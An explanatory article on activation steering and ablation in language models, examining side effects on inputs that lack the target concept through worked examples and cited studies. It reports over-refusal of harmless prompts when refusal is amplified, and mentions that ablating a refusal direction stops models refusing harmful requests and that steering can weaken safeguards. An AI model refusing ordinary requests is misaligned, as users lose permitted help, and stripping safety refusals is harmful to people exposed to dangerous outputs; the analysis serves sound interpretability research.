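# What steering and ablation do to inputs that lack the target concept

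## The operations, and what it means for a concept to be absent

Activation steering is a family of techniques for changing what a language model does while it runs. The developer edits the intermediate numbers that the model computes between prompt and answer, leaving the user's prompt and the model's weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged. Developers have tried this to make chatbots refuse dangerous requests more often, change the tone of their answers, and lose hazardous knowledge. Steering needs no retraining, and a developer can switch it off between requests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists steering among the ways that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, could support AI safety.

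The edit often runs on every request, but most requests to a chatbot have nothing to do with what the developer wanted to change. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, an edit meant for dangerous requests also runs on the other 999, and whether the developer can leave it on depends largely on how it affects those.

### Activations, directions and projections

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers, often several dozen. After each layer, the model holds an activation for each token, written h, which is a list of typically a few thousand numbers. Each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so an edit at layer 15 carries forward into every later layer. The edit also affects later tokens, because the model computes each token's activation partly from those of the tokens before it.

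A list of 4,000 numbers is also a point in a 4,000-dimensional space. Steering assumes that many concepts correspond to directions in this space, so the more of a concept there is in the text, the further the activation lies along that concept's direction. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis, and a good deal of evidence supports it, though it remains unproven.

To find the direction for harmfulness, for example, a developer collects two sets of prompts, perhaps two hundred harmful requests and two hundred harmless ones of similar length and form. The developer runs the model on all of them, records the activation at a chosen layer and token (often the last), averages each set, and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is the steering vector, v. The subtraction cancels what the two sets have in common, such as being in English or being questions,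 but it keeps every average difference between them, including those the developer didn't intend. If the harmful prompts mention chemistry more often, the vector will partly represent chemistry.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing that direction from a model's activations stopped the model from refusing harmful requests.

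Once the developer has scaled v to length one, the projection p = h·v measures how far an activation h lies along it. The projection is the sum of the products of matching entries in h and v. It can be negative, and the recipe doesn't make it zero for harmless text. The subtraction removes from v what the two sets share, but every activation still contains that shared part, which may well have a component along v.

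A developer who already has a classifier for the concept may want to steer with that instead. The classifier is usually a linear probe, which projects the activation onto a direction and compares the result with a threshold. But a good direction for detecting a concept can be a poor one for changing it. *stefanhex's shortform* explains why, using true and false statements as an example. The best probe direction is perpendicular to the plane that separates the two clusters of activations, and truth generally varies along a different direction. In the simple case where the features are uncorrelated, the difference between the two clusters' averages recovers the truth direction.

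Suppose, as a toy case with two-number activations, that harmfulness adds (1, 0) to an activation and violent vocabulary adds (1, 1). A prompt with harmfulness m and violent vocabulary w then has the activation (m + w, w). Subtracting the second number from the first, which amounts to projecting onto (1, −1), detects harmfulness perfectly because it recovers m. But steering with the same direction, by adding (1, −1), raises harmfulness by 2 and unintentionally lowers violent vocabulary by 1. Adding (1, 0) changes only harmfulness.

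The better steering direction, (1, 0), also has a drawback. The projection onto it is m + w, so a harmless prompt full of violent words can score as high as a harmful prompt written in polite language.

### Five ways to change a projection

Any activation h can be written as h = p·v + r, where p·v is the part along the steering vector v and r is the remainder, whose projection onto v is zero. The operations below all leave r unchanged and replace p with a new value p′, so the edited activation is h′ = h + (p′ − p)·v. They differ only in how they set p′.

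- Addition sets p′ = p + s, with the same s for every input. A negative s subtracts the concept.
- Directional ablation sets p′ = 0.
- Ablation to the baseline sets p′ = b, where b is the mean projection of concept-absent inputs.
- A cap sets p′ = min(p, c), so it acts only on projections above the threshold c.
- A floor sets p′ = max(p, f), so it acts only on projections below the threshold f.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A developer has a harmfulness direction and measures projections onto it at one layer. Harmless requests, the concept-absent inputs, average −4, and harmful ones average +2. Both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The baseline is therefore −4, and nonzero baselines also occur in real models. The steering vector's length before scaling is the gap between the two averages, so adding the vector once adds 6 to the projection.

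| Operation | New projection | Mean of harmless requests afterwards | Average distance moved, harmless | Average distance moved, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 6 | p + 6 | +2 | 6 | 6 |
| Subtract 6 | p − 6 | −10 | 6 | 6 |
| Ablate to zero | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Ablate to the baseline | −4 | −4 | 0.8 | 6 |
| Cap at −1 | min(p, −1) | −4 | under 0.001 | 3 |
| Floor at −1 | max(p, −1) | −1 | 3 | under 0.001 |

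Adding 6 gives harmless requests the same projection that harmful ones normally have. Later layers that rely on this projection then respond to a question about banana bread as they would to one about bombs.

Subtracting 6 moves the harmful requests to −4, where they look ordinary, as the developer wanted. But it also moves the harmless requests from −4 to −10, six standard deviations below normal. On a bell curve, an unedited harmless request would fall that low about once in a billion times. What the model does with such an activation depends partly on the concept. Some concepts seem to run along a scale with two meaningful ends. Sentiment is the standard example, since lowering it makes the text gloomy and raising it makes the text cheerful. Other concepts, such as refusal, look more like a switch, and a value far below "off" may have no sensible meaning. In that case, someone has to run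 the model to find out what it does, because arithmetic can't predict the output.

Ablation to zero sets an input to "no concept" only if inputs that lack the concept already sit at zero. In this example, harmless requests average −4 and harmful requests average +2. Ablation moves the harmless requests by 4, two thirds of the way to the harmful average, and moves the harmful requests, its intended target, by only 2. A detector with its threshold at −1, halfway between the two averages, would then flag every request.

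Ablation to the baseline fixes this. Harmless requests are scattered around −4 and all end at −4, so each moves by its own distance from the average. If the projections follow a bell curve, that distance averages about 0.8 standard deviations. But every input now has the same projection, so if the model was using the difference between −5 and −3, that information is lost. The same baseline also applies to all inputs. If programming questions average −6 and medical questions −2, setting both to −4 shifts each group's average by 2, in opposite directions.

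The cap at −1 changes harmless requests even less. It acts only on those more than three standard deviations above their average, leaving about 99.9% unchanged. But it lowers harmful requests only to −1, half the distance to the baseline, which may or may not be enough to change the model's answer. Lowering the cap to −3 would bring harmful requests within one standard deviation of the harmless average, but it would also move about 16% of harmless requests by roughly half a unit each.

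A floor is the reverse of a cap. It raises any value below its threshold, usually to keep a wanted property from falling too low. In this example, a floor at −1 would raise the values of nearly all harmless requests, while a floor at −7 would leave 99.9% of them unchanged. A cap or floor leaves ordinary inputs unchanged only when its threshold lies outside the range of their values.

The example gives each request one projection, whereas a real model has one for every token. If these figures described tokens, and each token varied independently, a thousand-token answer would contain one or two tokens past the cap, each moving by about 0.3. That is still a small edit, but "99.9% untouched" would no longer mean that 99.9% of answers come out identical.

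The other, more important caution is that the distance an activation moves doesn't measure damage. A shift of 6 may have little effect if later layers make little use of that direction, while a shift of 0.8 could make the model refuse a borderline request it would otherwise have answered. A developer can use the table to decide where to look for problems, but can confirm them only by checking the model's outputs.

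### Three kinds of input that lack the concept

Whether an input is "concept-absent" depends on the target concept. A request in slang for help with a pipe bomb contains the concept if the target is harmfulness, but lacks it if the target is a formal tone. Inputs can lack a concept in different ways, and an intervention can be safe on one kind of concept-absent input and bad on another.

Most inputs a model receives in use are unrelated to the target concept. If the target is harmfulness, these are inputs such as recipes, spreadsheet formulas and translations. They should be near the baseline, and the damage to look for is general: wrong answers, clumsy prose or, at high steering strengths, collapse into repetition. Unrelated text is easy to collect, and existing benchmarks cover a lot of it.

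Benign neighbours are harmless prompts that share words or structure with harmful ones, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" When an intervention is meant to make the model more careful, the risk with these prompts is over-refusal. The earlier toy case shows why they are difficult. A harmless prompt with a lot of violent vocabulary has m = 0 and w = 2. Its activation is (2, 2), and its projection onto the harmfulness direction (1, 0) is 2, all of it from the vocabulary. Directional ablation turns the activation into (0, 2). A later layer that computes harmfulness by subtracting the second number from the first would have correctly got 0 before ablation but now gets −2, so ablation has changed the model's reading of a prompt that never contained the concept.

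Benign neighbours are a problem for caps too. In the main example, suppose benign neighbours average −2 and other harmless requests average −4, with the same spread. A cap at −1 then acts on about 16% of the neighbours, more than a hundred times the rate for the other requests. A developer who tested only on recipes and spreadsheets would miss this higher rate.

Some inputs lack the target concept but involve another safety property. For example, a company might steer its chatbot towards a warmer tone, and a user might ask that chatbot how to make a nerve agent. The request has nothing to do with tone, but the model still needs to refuse it, and *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025) reports that activation steering can weaken a model's safeguards. Such inputs may be rare in ordinary traffic, so failures on them will barely change an average over all traffic, even though one failure can do more harm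 than slightly worse answers to a thousand harmless requests.

### A rule of thumb

Much of the practical advice on steering concerns features from a sparse autoencoder rather than a direction made from two sets of prompts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model which learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of parts:

h ≈ h₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here h₀ is a constant offset, each d is a fixed direction of length one, and each f measures how strongly the corresponding feature is present. The f values are never negative, and on any given token most of them are exactly zero. A feature "fires" when its value is above zero. The encoder is the part of the autoencoder that computes these values.

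To clamp a feature means to set its value to some chosen number c, which changes the activation to h + (c − f)·d. With c = 0, the clamp switches the feature off. If the feature wasn't firing in the first place, then f was already 0 and the activation stays as it was, to the last decimal. (This holds if the developer edits the original activation. Swapping in the autoencoder's whole reconstruction would alter every input, because the reconstruction is only approximate.)

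With any other c, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a developer clamps a refusal feature to a high value, such as 10, on every token to make the model more cautious. The clamp raises the feature by 2 on tokens where it was at 8, and by the full 10 on tokens where it wasn't firing, so it works as plain addition on exactly the inputs that lack the concept. One way to avoid this is to clamp only where the feature is already above zero. *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) uses this method to remove chosen knowledge from a model.

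The rule of thumb comes from an online discussion under a post by Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, about a case in which clamping features kept a model from writing regular expressions. A commenter said that clamping a feature does nothing when the feature doesn't fire, so it wasn't very surprising that clamping did less damage than a prompt, which is present on every input. Someone asked whether this wasn't true of any clamp to zero. The commenter largely agreed and added that ablation should also be fairly harmless unless the direction is present, whereas adding a vector probably always has side effects.

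The claim about clamps is true by arithmetic, at least for clamps to zero and clamps that act only on firing features. How well the encoder works as a classifier is still uncertain, and a lot depends on it, as the commenter also noted. If the feature fires on benign neighbours, the clamp will act on them.

The part about ablation is shakier because "the direction was present" can mean two things. If it means that the projection was far from zero, the rule is close to a tautology, since ablation changes little where there is little to remove. If it means that the concept was in the text, the rule holds only if concept-absent inputs have projections near zero. In the worked example, their projections are −4, and ablation moves them further than any other inputs. Someone who reads the rule the second way without measuring the baseline could do real damage with an operation that is supposed to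 be safe.

The claim about addition is the most plausible of the three as a default, because addition shifts every activation by the same amount whatever the text. But "probably always" is a claim about behaviour, and a small enough shift might not change behaviour detectably.

All of this was informal and hedged, so it is best treated as a claim to test. A later paper, *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026), describes steering with sparse autoencoder features as rarely clean, because the same intervention can act differently in different contexts and can disturb unrelated features. Duan used statistics of the features in four models (Pythia-70M-deduped, GPT-2-small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B) to try to predict, before any steering, how stable a feature's effect is across contexts and how far the disturbance spreads.

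## Adding a vector to every input

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that additive steering amounts to editing the model's weights, because it applies the same shift to every input. A linear layer computes Wh + b, where the matrix W multiplies the incoming activation h and the bias b is a fixed list of numbers. Adding the steering vector v, scaled by s, gives Wh + (b + s·v), which is the same layer with a different bias, so everyone who uses the chatbot while steering is on gets a slightly different model.

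The term s·v is a bias, so it stays the same whatever the input. LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small correction to W, changes the layer's output by an amount that depends on h, so training could in principle make that change close to zero on text that lacks the concept.

Adding the same vector to every input can affect outputs differently, because the layers that follow aren't linear. On many inputs that lack the concept, it has no noticeable effect. On others, the concept may appear in an answer where it doesn't belong, the answer may get worse in ways unrelated to the concept, or the behaviour may change in a direction the developer didn't intend. These failures can occur together, but a test for one can easily miss the others.

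### The concept turns up where it doesn't belong

The best-known example is *Golden Gate Claude*, a demonstration that Anthropic put online for 24 hours in May 2024. Its researchers had found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that activated on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and they increased its activation in every conversation. Most replies then mentioned the bridge, even when it wasn't relevant. When a user asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day.

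In nearly every conversation, this clamp worked as plain addition. But Anthropic wanted people to see the effect and didn't report how many irrelevant mentions occurred at different strengths. The demonstration proves that the failure exists but gives little evidence of how strong an edit must be to cause it.

When the vector added to every input represents a bridge, the imposed concept is unusually easy to spot in the model's output. Imposed warmth or caution looks like the model's style. Adding a refusal vector to every input can make a model refuse harmless prompts.

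A system prompt, the text a developer places before each conversation, is also present on every input. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to repeat the demonstration with an open model, found that steering still worked less well than a simple instruction in the system prompt. Unlike a vector, an instruction can also contain a condition, such as "mention the tower when the user asks about Paris".

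### Capability falls even when the concept stays out of sight

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, amplified a refusal feature to make a model reject more unsafe prompts. The model rejected more of them, but its scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning fell as they raised the feature's value. They found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so the model still answered the questions but got more of them wrong.

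Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, built a vector that reduces toxicity and added it to every token that Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, generated in reply to everyday instructions. The answers presumably had very little toxicity to remove. Their perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, rose from 23.0 to 41.2. The answers also became more repetitive, with the share of distinct word pairs falling from 0.91 to 0.68. Two other language models, used as judges, preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one only 43% and 45% of the time.

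The same experiment also tested a written safety instruction in place of the vector. The judges liked those answers (42% and 46%) about as little as the ones produced with the vector, but their perplexity was 23.5, almost the same as without any intervention. A developer who looked only at the judges' preferences would have concluded that the instruction and the vector harmed the answers equally, although only the vector had damaged the prose.

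### The validity-decay model

Steering a model away from toxicity can also make it write a worse recipe. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives a common hypothesis that the added vector pushes activations outside the range the later layers were trained on, which makes those layers produce incoherent or low-quality text. Xu and colleagues express this idea as a formula.

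They assume that the activations of inputs a model handles well lie on or near a region much smaller than the whole space, which they call a manifold. They also assume that the later layers decode an activation less reliably the further it lies from that region. Let D(s) be the average reliability, or validity, after adding a vector at strength s. It runs from 0 to 1, and for positive strengths the formula is:

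D(s) = (1 + (s − s₊)² / L₊)^(−p₊)

Here s₊ is the strength at which the steered activation reaches the region, L₊ sets how far the activation can move past that point before validity drops much, and p₊ sets how steep the drop is. L₊ is large if the vector runs along the region and small if it cuts across it. Negative strengths have three separate parameters because models often respond differently to adding and subtracting the vector.

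To test the formula, Xu and colleagues gave the model questions that each came with two prepared answers, one showing the concept and one showing its opposite. For a restaurant review, these might be a glowing answer and a scathing one. "Preference" is the log of the ratio between the model's probabilities for the two. "Utility" is the log-odds of the two probabilities added together, and it stands for the model's ability to give a sensible answer of either kind. The predictions are:

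preference = (αs + β)·D(s) + b

utility = β′·D(s) + b′

The number α measures how well the steering vector lines up with the concept, and β, b, β′ and b′ are constants. Strength affects preference both directly and through D, but it affects utility only through D, because Xu and colleagues assume the steering vector has almost no component along the direction that carries utility. They fit D separately for preference and utility.

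As an invented example, suppose s₊ = 0, L₊ = 100, p₊ = 1, α = 1 and β = b = 0, with the same D for both quantities.

| Strength s | Validity D(s) | Preference s·D(s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 4.0 |

The first unit of strength barely lowers validity. Raising the strength from 5 to 10 increases preference by one more unit and lowers validity by 0.3, and beyond 10 both fall. Inputs that lack the concept have the full drop in validity but don't benefit from the extra preference. The best strength for mixed traffic is therefore lower than for inputs that contain the concept, and it decreases as those inputs get rarer.

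Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using questions about psychopathy, power-seeking and ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench. For vectors made by subtracting averages, the curves accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation (R² of 0.95 to 0.99). LoRA and direct changes to the weights gave similar curves when scaled in the same way, so the decline at high strength isn't unique to steering vectors.

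The fits are stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for the explanation behind it. A formula with three adjustable numbers on each side of zero, plus constants, can fit many smooth humps, and the fits use no measurement of how far any activation lies from the supposed region. Utility is also a narrow measure, because it depends on how probable the model finds two prepared answers. If the steered model gives a good answer in different words, the prepared answers become less probable and the change counts as damage.

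A more important limitation for concept-absent inputs is that every test question had one answer that showed the concept and one that showed its opposite. A question about a spreadsheet formula has no such pair. D(s) is also an average, so it can stay high even when performance drops sharply on a few kinds of input. A developer can expect losses to start small and then grow faster, but has to test on ordinary traffic to find where that faster growth begins.

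### How much steering a model tolerates

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early study, reports roughly this pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers tested 29 features related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, held up between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. The range was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. The strengths are in that experiment's own units, so a developer can't apply the limit of 5 to another model.

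Even inside the range, steering a feature affected subjects other than the chosen one. Moving a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's measured gender bias by 10% and its age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22%, while a feature about immigration raised it by about 4%. Anthropic had picked the features by looking at the text on which they fired, and concluded that this didn't reliably predict what they would do when turned up.

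Steering with a feature for considering multiple perspectives reduced bias in all nine categories tested without lowering the model's accuracy on the bias questions, so adding a vector doesn't always do measurable harm. But the study covered only 29 features out of millions and relied on multiple-choice questions, with ten sampled answers for each.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, instead set the acceptable loss first and then measured how much steering it allowed. The study covered four open chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Steering each behaviour in both directions gave 56 combinations. For each, Raj picked the setting that changed behaviour most while keeping losses on three multiple-choice benchmarks within the budget. The lower end of a 95% confidence interval, not just the average, had to stay within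 that budget. Raj then tested the chosen settings, unchanged, on new questions.

| Allowed loss | Combinations with any usable steering | Still within budget and effective on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

At the 1-point budget, most failures concerned capability, since 23 of the 24 settings still changed behaviour as intended. Raj acknowledges that some of these failures may come from wide confidence intervals rather than real damage. Even so, a developer who can accept a loss of only one point will often find it best not to use this kind of steering.

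The three benchmarks also missed much of the damage to performance. Raj tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on school mathematics problems and Wikipedia text, neither of which had been used to choose them. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by an average of 10.2 percentage points. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word, rose by 6.6% on the Wikipedia text. Because the mathematics test had only 64 questions, just 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear drop individually, but the average drop was well over the budget. One likely reason for the larger drop in mathematics is that a worked solution needs many correct tokens in a row, whereas a multiple-choice answer needs one.

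### Behaviour moves the wrong way

On many individual inputs, adding the vector shifts the model's behaviour in the opposite direction to the one intended. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) called such inputs "anti-steerable" and found that they made up almost half of many datasets. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested several wordings of the prompts used to build the vectors, and with each one, between 29% and 43% of samples shifted the wrong way. An average effect in the intended direction can therefore hide a large minority of reversals. The questions in these studies were about the target behaviour, so the percentages may not hold for unrelated inputs such as recipes and spreadsheets.

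Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap, and a steering vector for one concept will contain a bit of others. This extra part helps the target concept appear on some inputs and hinders it on others. Gao and colleagues argue that a developer can estimate the size of the extra part, but can't tell from the same information whether it will help or hinder on a particular input.

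Other vectors have the wrong effect consistently across inputs. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found vectors that detect a concept very well but suppress it when added. Similarly, a running air conditioner is good evidence of a hot day, but switching on another makes the room colder. This finding goes further than the earlier point that a good direction for detecting a concept can be a poor one for changing it, because these vectors work quite well in reverse.

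Torop and colleagues studied attention heads, the components in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They made a steering vector for each head by subtracting averages in the usual way, then added and subtracted it at more than 40 strengths, discarding those at which the output degenerated. They tested three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on five concepts, including truthfulness, refusal and wealth-seeking. For each pairing of model and concept, they picked three strongly inverted vectors and three regular ones, for a total of 45 of each. One inverted vector, for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B, scored 0.97 as a detector, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, yet adding more of it made the model choose the wealth-seeking answer less often. Because they selected the clearest cases, the count of 45 doesn't measure how common inversion is.

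A developer who subtracts such a vector to reduce wealth-seeking would be encouraging it, possibly on every request the model receives. The obvious check is to generate answers at several strengths and score them, but this gets expensive with hundreds of heads. Torop and colleagues devised a cheaper check, the "spoof score", which needs no generated text:

1. Add the head's vector at several positive and negative strengths while the model processes questions related to the concept.
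2. At each later head that is itself a good detector of the concept, record how far the projection onto that head's own vector moves, relative to its normal spread.
3. Fit a straight line to those movements against the strength, and take its slope.
4. Average the slopes over all the later heads.

A positive average means that adding the vector makes the concept look more present later in the model, as expected. A negative average suggests that the vector is inverted. The sign of the average classified 81% of the 90 vectors correctly. Torop and colleagues then applied this test to an existing method that steers the heads that best detect the concept, all with the same sign. Flipping the sign of the heads with negative scores improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. The three exceptions were all in the Qwen model.

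The check is wrong for about one vector in five, so it is better for deciding which vectors to test than for approving them. Torop and colleagues also tried it only on single heads, while much steering edits the whole activation after a layer.

Steering vectors can have the opposite of their intended effect, and reversing the sign may not be enough to fix this. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (*The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, 2026) edited whole activations in three models and found such inverted vectors on three of four tasks. A vector meant to strengthen refusal of harmful requests lowered Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate from 78% to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer. At one layer, reversing the sign brought the rate to 68%, still below the original 78%.

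Azizi and colleagues attribute the problem to a small part of the vector. They estimated how sharply the model's output curves as the steering vector changes in each direction, and found a few directions along which tiny changes had large and erratic effects. These directions made up only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length. Subtracting them from the original vector, without flipping its sign, gave a refusal rate of 98% at that same layer, and the cleaned vector beat the original in all 25 comparisons of generated text.

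Developers can't easily predict how often inversion will occur at the level of whole layers. Raj tested the same three models, among others, and found an average effect in the intended direction. Azizi and colleagues built each vector from 20 pairs of examples and tested a handful of layers, whereas Raj used between 204 and 900 pairs and chose the layer where the vector worked best. These differences probably matter, and using more examples and choosing the layer deliberately may prevent many inversions.

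Raj's choices, made with multiple-choice questions, didn't always work for free-form answers. Adding the hallucination vector and subtracting it both raised the hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. Subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusal as intended, but adding it didn't increase refusal. A developer should check the sign on the kind of output that users will see.

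### Choosing the strength

A raw strength is hard to interpret by itself, because vectors differ in length and activation lengths tend to vary by layer. Raj therefore divides the length of the added vector by the typical length of an activation at that layer. If activations there have a length of about 100 and the added vector has a length of 20, the relative strength is 0.2. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) also adjusts strength for the layer.

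Relative strength predicted the damage on unrelated text well. Across Raj's settings, its rank correlation with the loss on Wikipedia text was 0.82, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together. But it did not guarantee an effect on the target behaviours, since random vectors of the same length barely changed them.

Some requests also need strong steering before the answer changes. If a developer sets a fixed strength high enough for those, requests that need little or no steering get the same amount. A sensible procedure is to start at zero, raise the strength in steps, measure the target behaviour and the quality of ordinary answers at each step, and keep zero as an option for the final setting.

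### Choosing the layer

Raj found that the most effective layers were 11 to 16 of 32 in the two Llama models and Mistral, but 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen. A layer number from another model is therefore a poor starting point, even when rescaled to the new model's depth.

The usual way to choose a layer is to try them all and keep the one with the largest effect on the target behaviour. This ignores the effect on inputs that lack the concept. Raj also chose the layer this way, and considered capability only when setting the strength at that layer. A layer with a slightly smaller effect on the target behaviour might do much less harm to ordinary answers. One reason to suspect this is that steering one behaviour changed the others most at about 42% of the model's depth, which is within the range where steering worked best in three of the four models. To find out, a developer can compare the best few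 layers at strengths that produce the same change in the target behaviour, then choose the one with the smallest loss on ordinary inputs.

### Choosing the tokens

A developer can add the vector to the user's prompt, to the answer as the model generates it, or to both. An edit to the prompt also affects every token of the answer. Anthropic edited the whole prompt in its 2024 study and later listed this as a weakness, suggesting that steering only the response might give cleaner results.

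Gao and colleagues measured how much the choice matters by looking for the lowest strength at which each option made most outputs nonsensical or heavily repetitive.

| Tokens edited | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All answer tokens | 50 | 80 |

Editing everything caused collapse at a strength 17 to 27 times lower than editing only the answer did. But a given strength may also change the target behaviour less when it acts on fewer tokens, so the table doesn't show that editing only the answer is that much safer. Developers need to compare the damage at equal effect. The answers were also at most 32 tokens long. In a long answer, the edit acts on hundreds of tokens, each of which depends on earlier edited ones, so the tolerable strength could be much lower.

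Steering only some of the answer's tokens reduces the damage. Eshraghi and colleagues added their toxicity vector to randomly chosen tokens and measured the perplexity of answers to everyday instructions. Perplexity was 23.0 with no steering, 25.6 with 20% of tokens steered, 30.2 with 50%, 39.9 with 80%, and 41.2 with every token steered. The change in the target behaviour shrank as well, so skipping tokens at random, regardless of whether they needed the edit, is largely another way of reducing the steering strength.

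## Removing a concept that is not there

Directional ablation seems to avoid these problems because it removes only the component an activation already has along the steering vector. If a polite email contains no rudeness, ablating rudeness should leave its activations unchanged.

That holds only if the email's projection is already close to zero, as the worked example in the first section showed. In real models, the projection is often not close to zero.

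### Why the baseline is rarely zero

Activations are offset in a consistent direction from the origin, the point where every value is zero, so zero is not the natural baseline. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) confirmed this offset in a range of open models in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*.

They averaged GPT-2 XL's activations separately over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, and looked up which words each average favoured. The top five words were the same for all three genres, starting with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After they subtracted the average activation over a sample of training text, the fantasy list began with "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports list included "victorious". The raw averages consisted mostly of a component that all the stories shared. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean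 Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, likewise found that average token activations in GPT-2 and Gemma-2 lie far from the origin compared with how much they vary.

A shared component gives inputs that lack the concept a nonzero baseline unless the steering vector is perpendicular to it. In a space with 4,000 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√4000, or 0.016. But if the shared component has a length of 250, even that small cosine gives a baseline of 4.

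A steering vector, however, is the difference between two average activations, not a random direction. If the activations have a larger shared component on text with the concept than on text without it, the vector contains some of that component, and the cosine can be many times higher than chance.

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) states the condition formally for edits that multiply the activation by a matrix and add a constant. The best such edit removes every linear trace of a concept while moving activations as little as possible on average. Plain ablation is the best edit if activations average zero and vary equally and independently in every direction. Otherwise, the best edit is LEACE, an existing method whose constant term keeps the overall average where it was.

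They also compared plain ablation with LEACE by trying to erase "horse" from several models. Another language model scored, from 0 to 10, how strongly a topic appeared in the output. In Qwen2.5-7B, plain ablation at three times its normal strength lowered the horse score from 8.7 to 3.6. But on prompts about legislators, it also lowered the legislator score from 8.5 to 3.9. LEACE at the same multiple lowered the horse score to 0.6 and kept the scores for all five unrelated topics at 8.3 or above.

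This is weaker evidence about baselines than it looks. At normal strength, neither method changed any of the scores much, including those for horses, so the damage came from removing more than was there. LEACE also adjusts for unequal variation, so the constant term may not explain LEACE's advantage. In Llama-2-7B, LEACE at triple strength also roughly halved the scores for the unrelated topics.

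### Affine concept editing

In *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) correct only the baseline used in ablation. They object to the assumption that the origin represents the absence of a concept, because typical activations are often far from the origin and most behaviours are typically present in a model to some degree. They replace the origin with a reference point that the developer chooses. In the notation used so far, with v scaled to length one, their derivation is as follows.

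1. Plain ablation starts from h = p·v + r, where r is perpendicular to v, and deletes the first term.
2. Choose a reference point h₀ and describe the activation by its displacement from that point: h = h₀ + (h − h₀).
3. Split the displacement instead of the activation. Its component along v is p − p₀, where p₀ = h₀·v is the reference point's own projection. Call the perpendicular rest q. Then h = h₀ + (p − p₀)·v + q.
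4. Delete the middle term. This leaves h′ = h₀ + q, which equals h − p·v + p₀·v.

The first two terms of that result, h − p·v, are plain ablation, and p₀·v is the correction term. An activation now moves by |p − p₀| instead of |p|. The method is called affine concept editing because p − p₀ is an affine function of the activation, meaning a linear function plus a constant.

We still have to choose h₀, but only its projection p₀ matters because the rest cancels out. Marshall and colleagues require the edited activations to have the same average projection as examples without the behaviour. Every edited activation has projection p₀, so p₀ must equal the average projection over concept-absent inputs, which is the baseline b. This is the "ablation to the baseline" in the first section's table of operations.

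The full method then adds α times the original difference between the two averages. At α = 0, every input gets the average projection of examples without the behaviour, and at α = 1, every input gets the average projection of examples with it. The value of α therefore controls the behaviour much more tightly than addition does, regardless of the prompt. At α = 1, Llama 3 8B refused a harmless request for things to consider in a career change. Marshall and colleagues note that such control isn't always desirable. A developer who wants to leave ordinary requests alone needs to set α to 0.

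Without the correction term, ablation can stop a model from producing language. Marshall and colleagues tried ablation with and without the term on Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. The model produced digits, punctuation and fragments of words under plain ablation, but wrote coherent sentences when the correction term was included. They inspected the activations and found that plain ablation was too strong an edit in this model, though not in Llama 2.

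The published comparison uses a single harmful prompt. It shows that the correction can restore fluency, but not how often plain ablation fails or how good the answers to harmless requests are afterwards. Marshall and colleagues also chose the layer by looking at results, and they report that a badly chosen layer can produce nonsense by itself.

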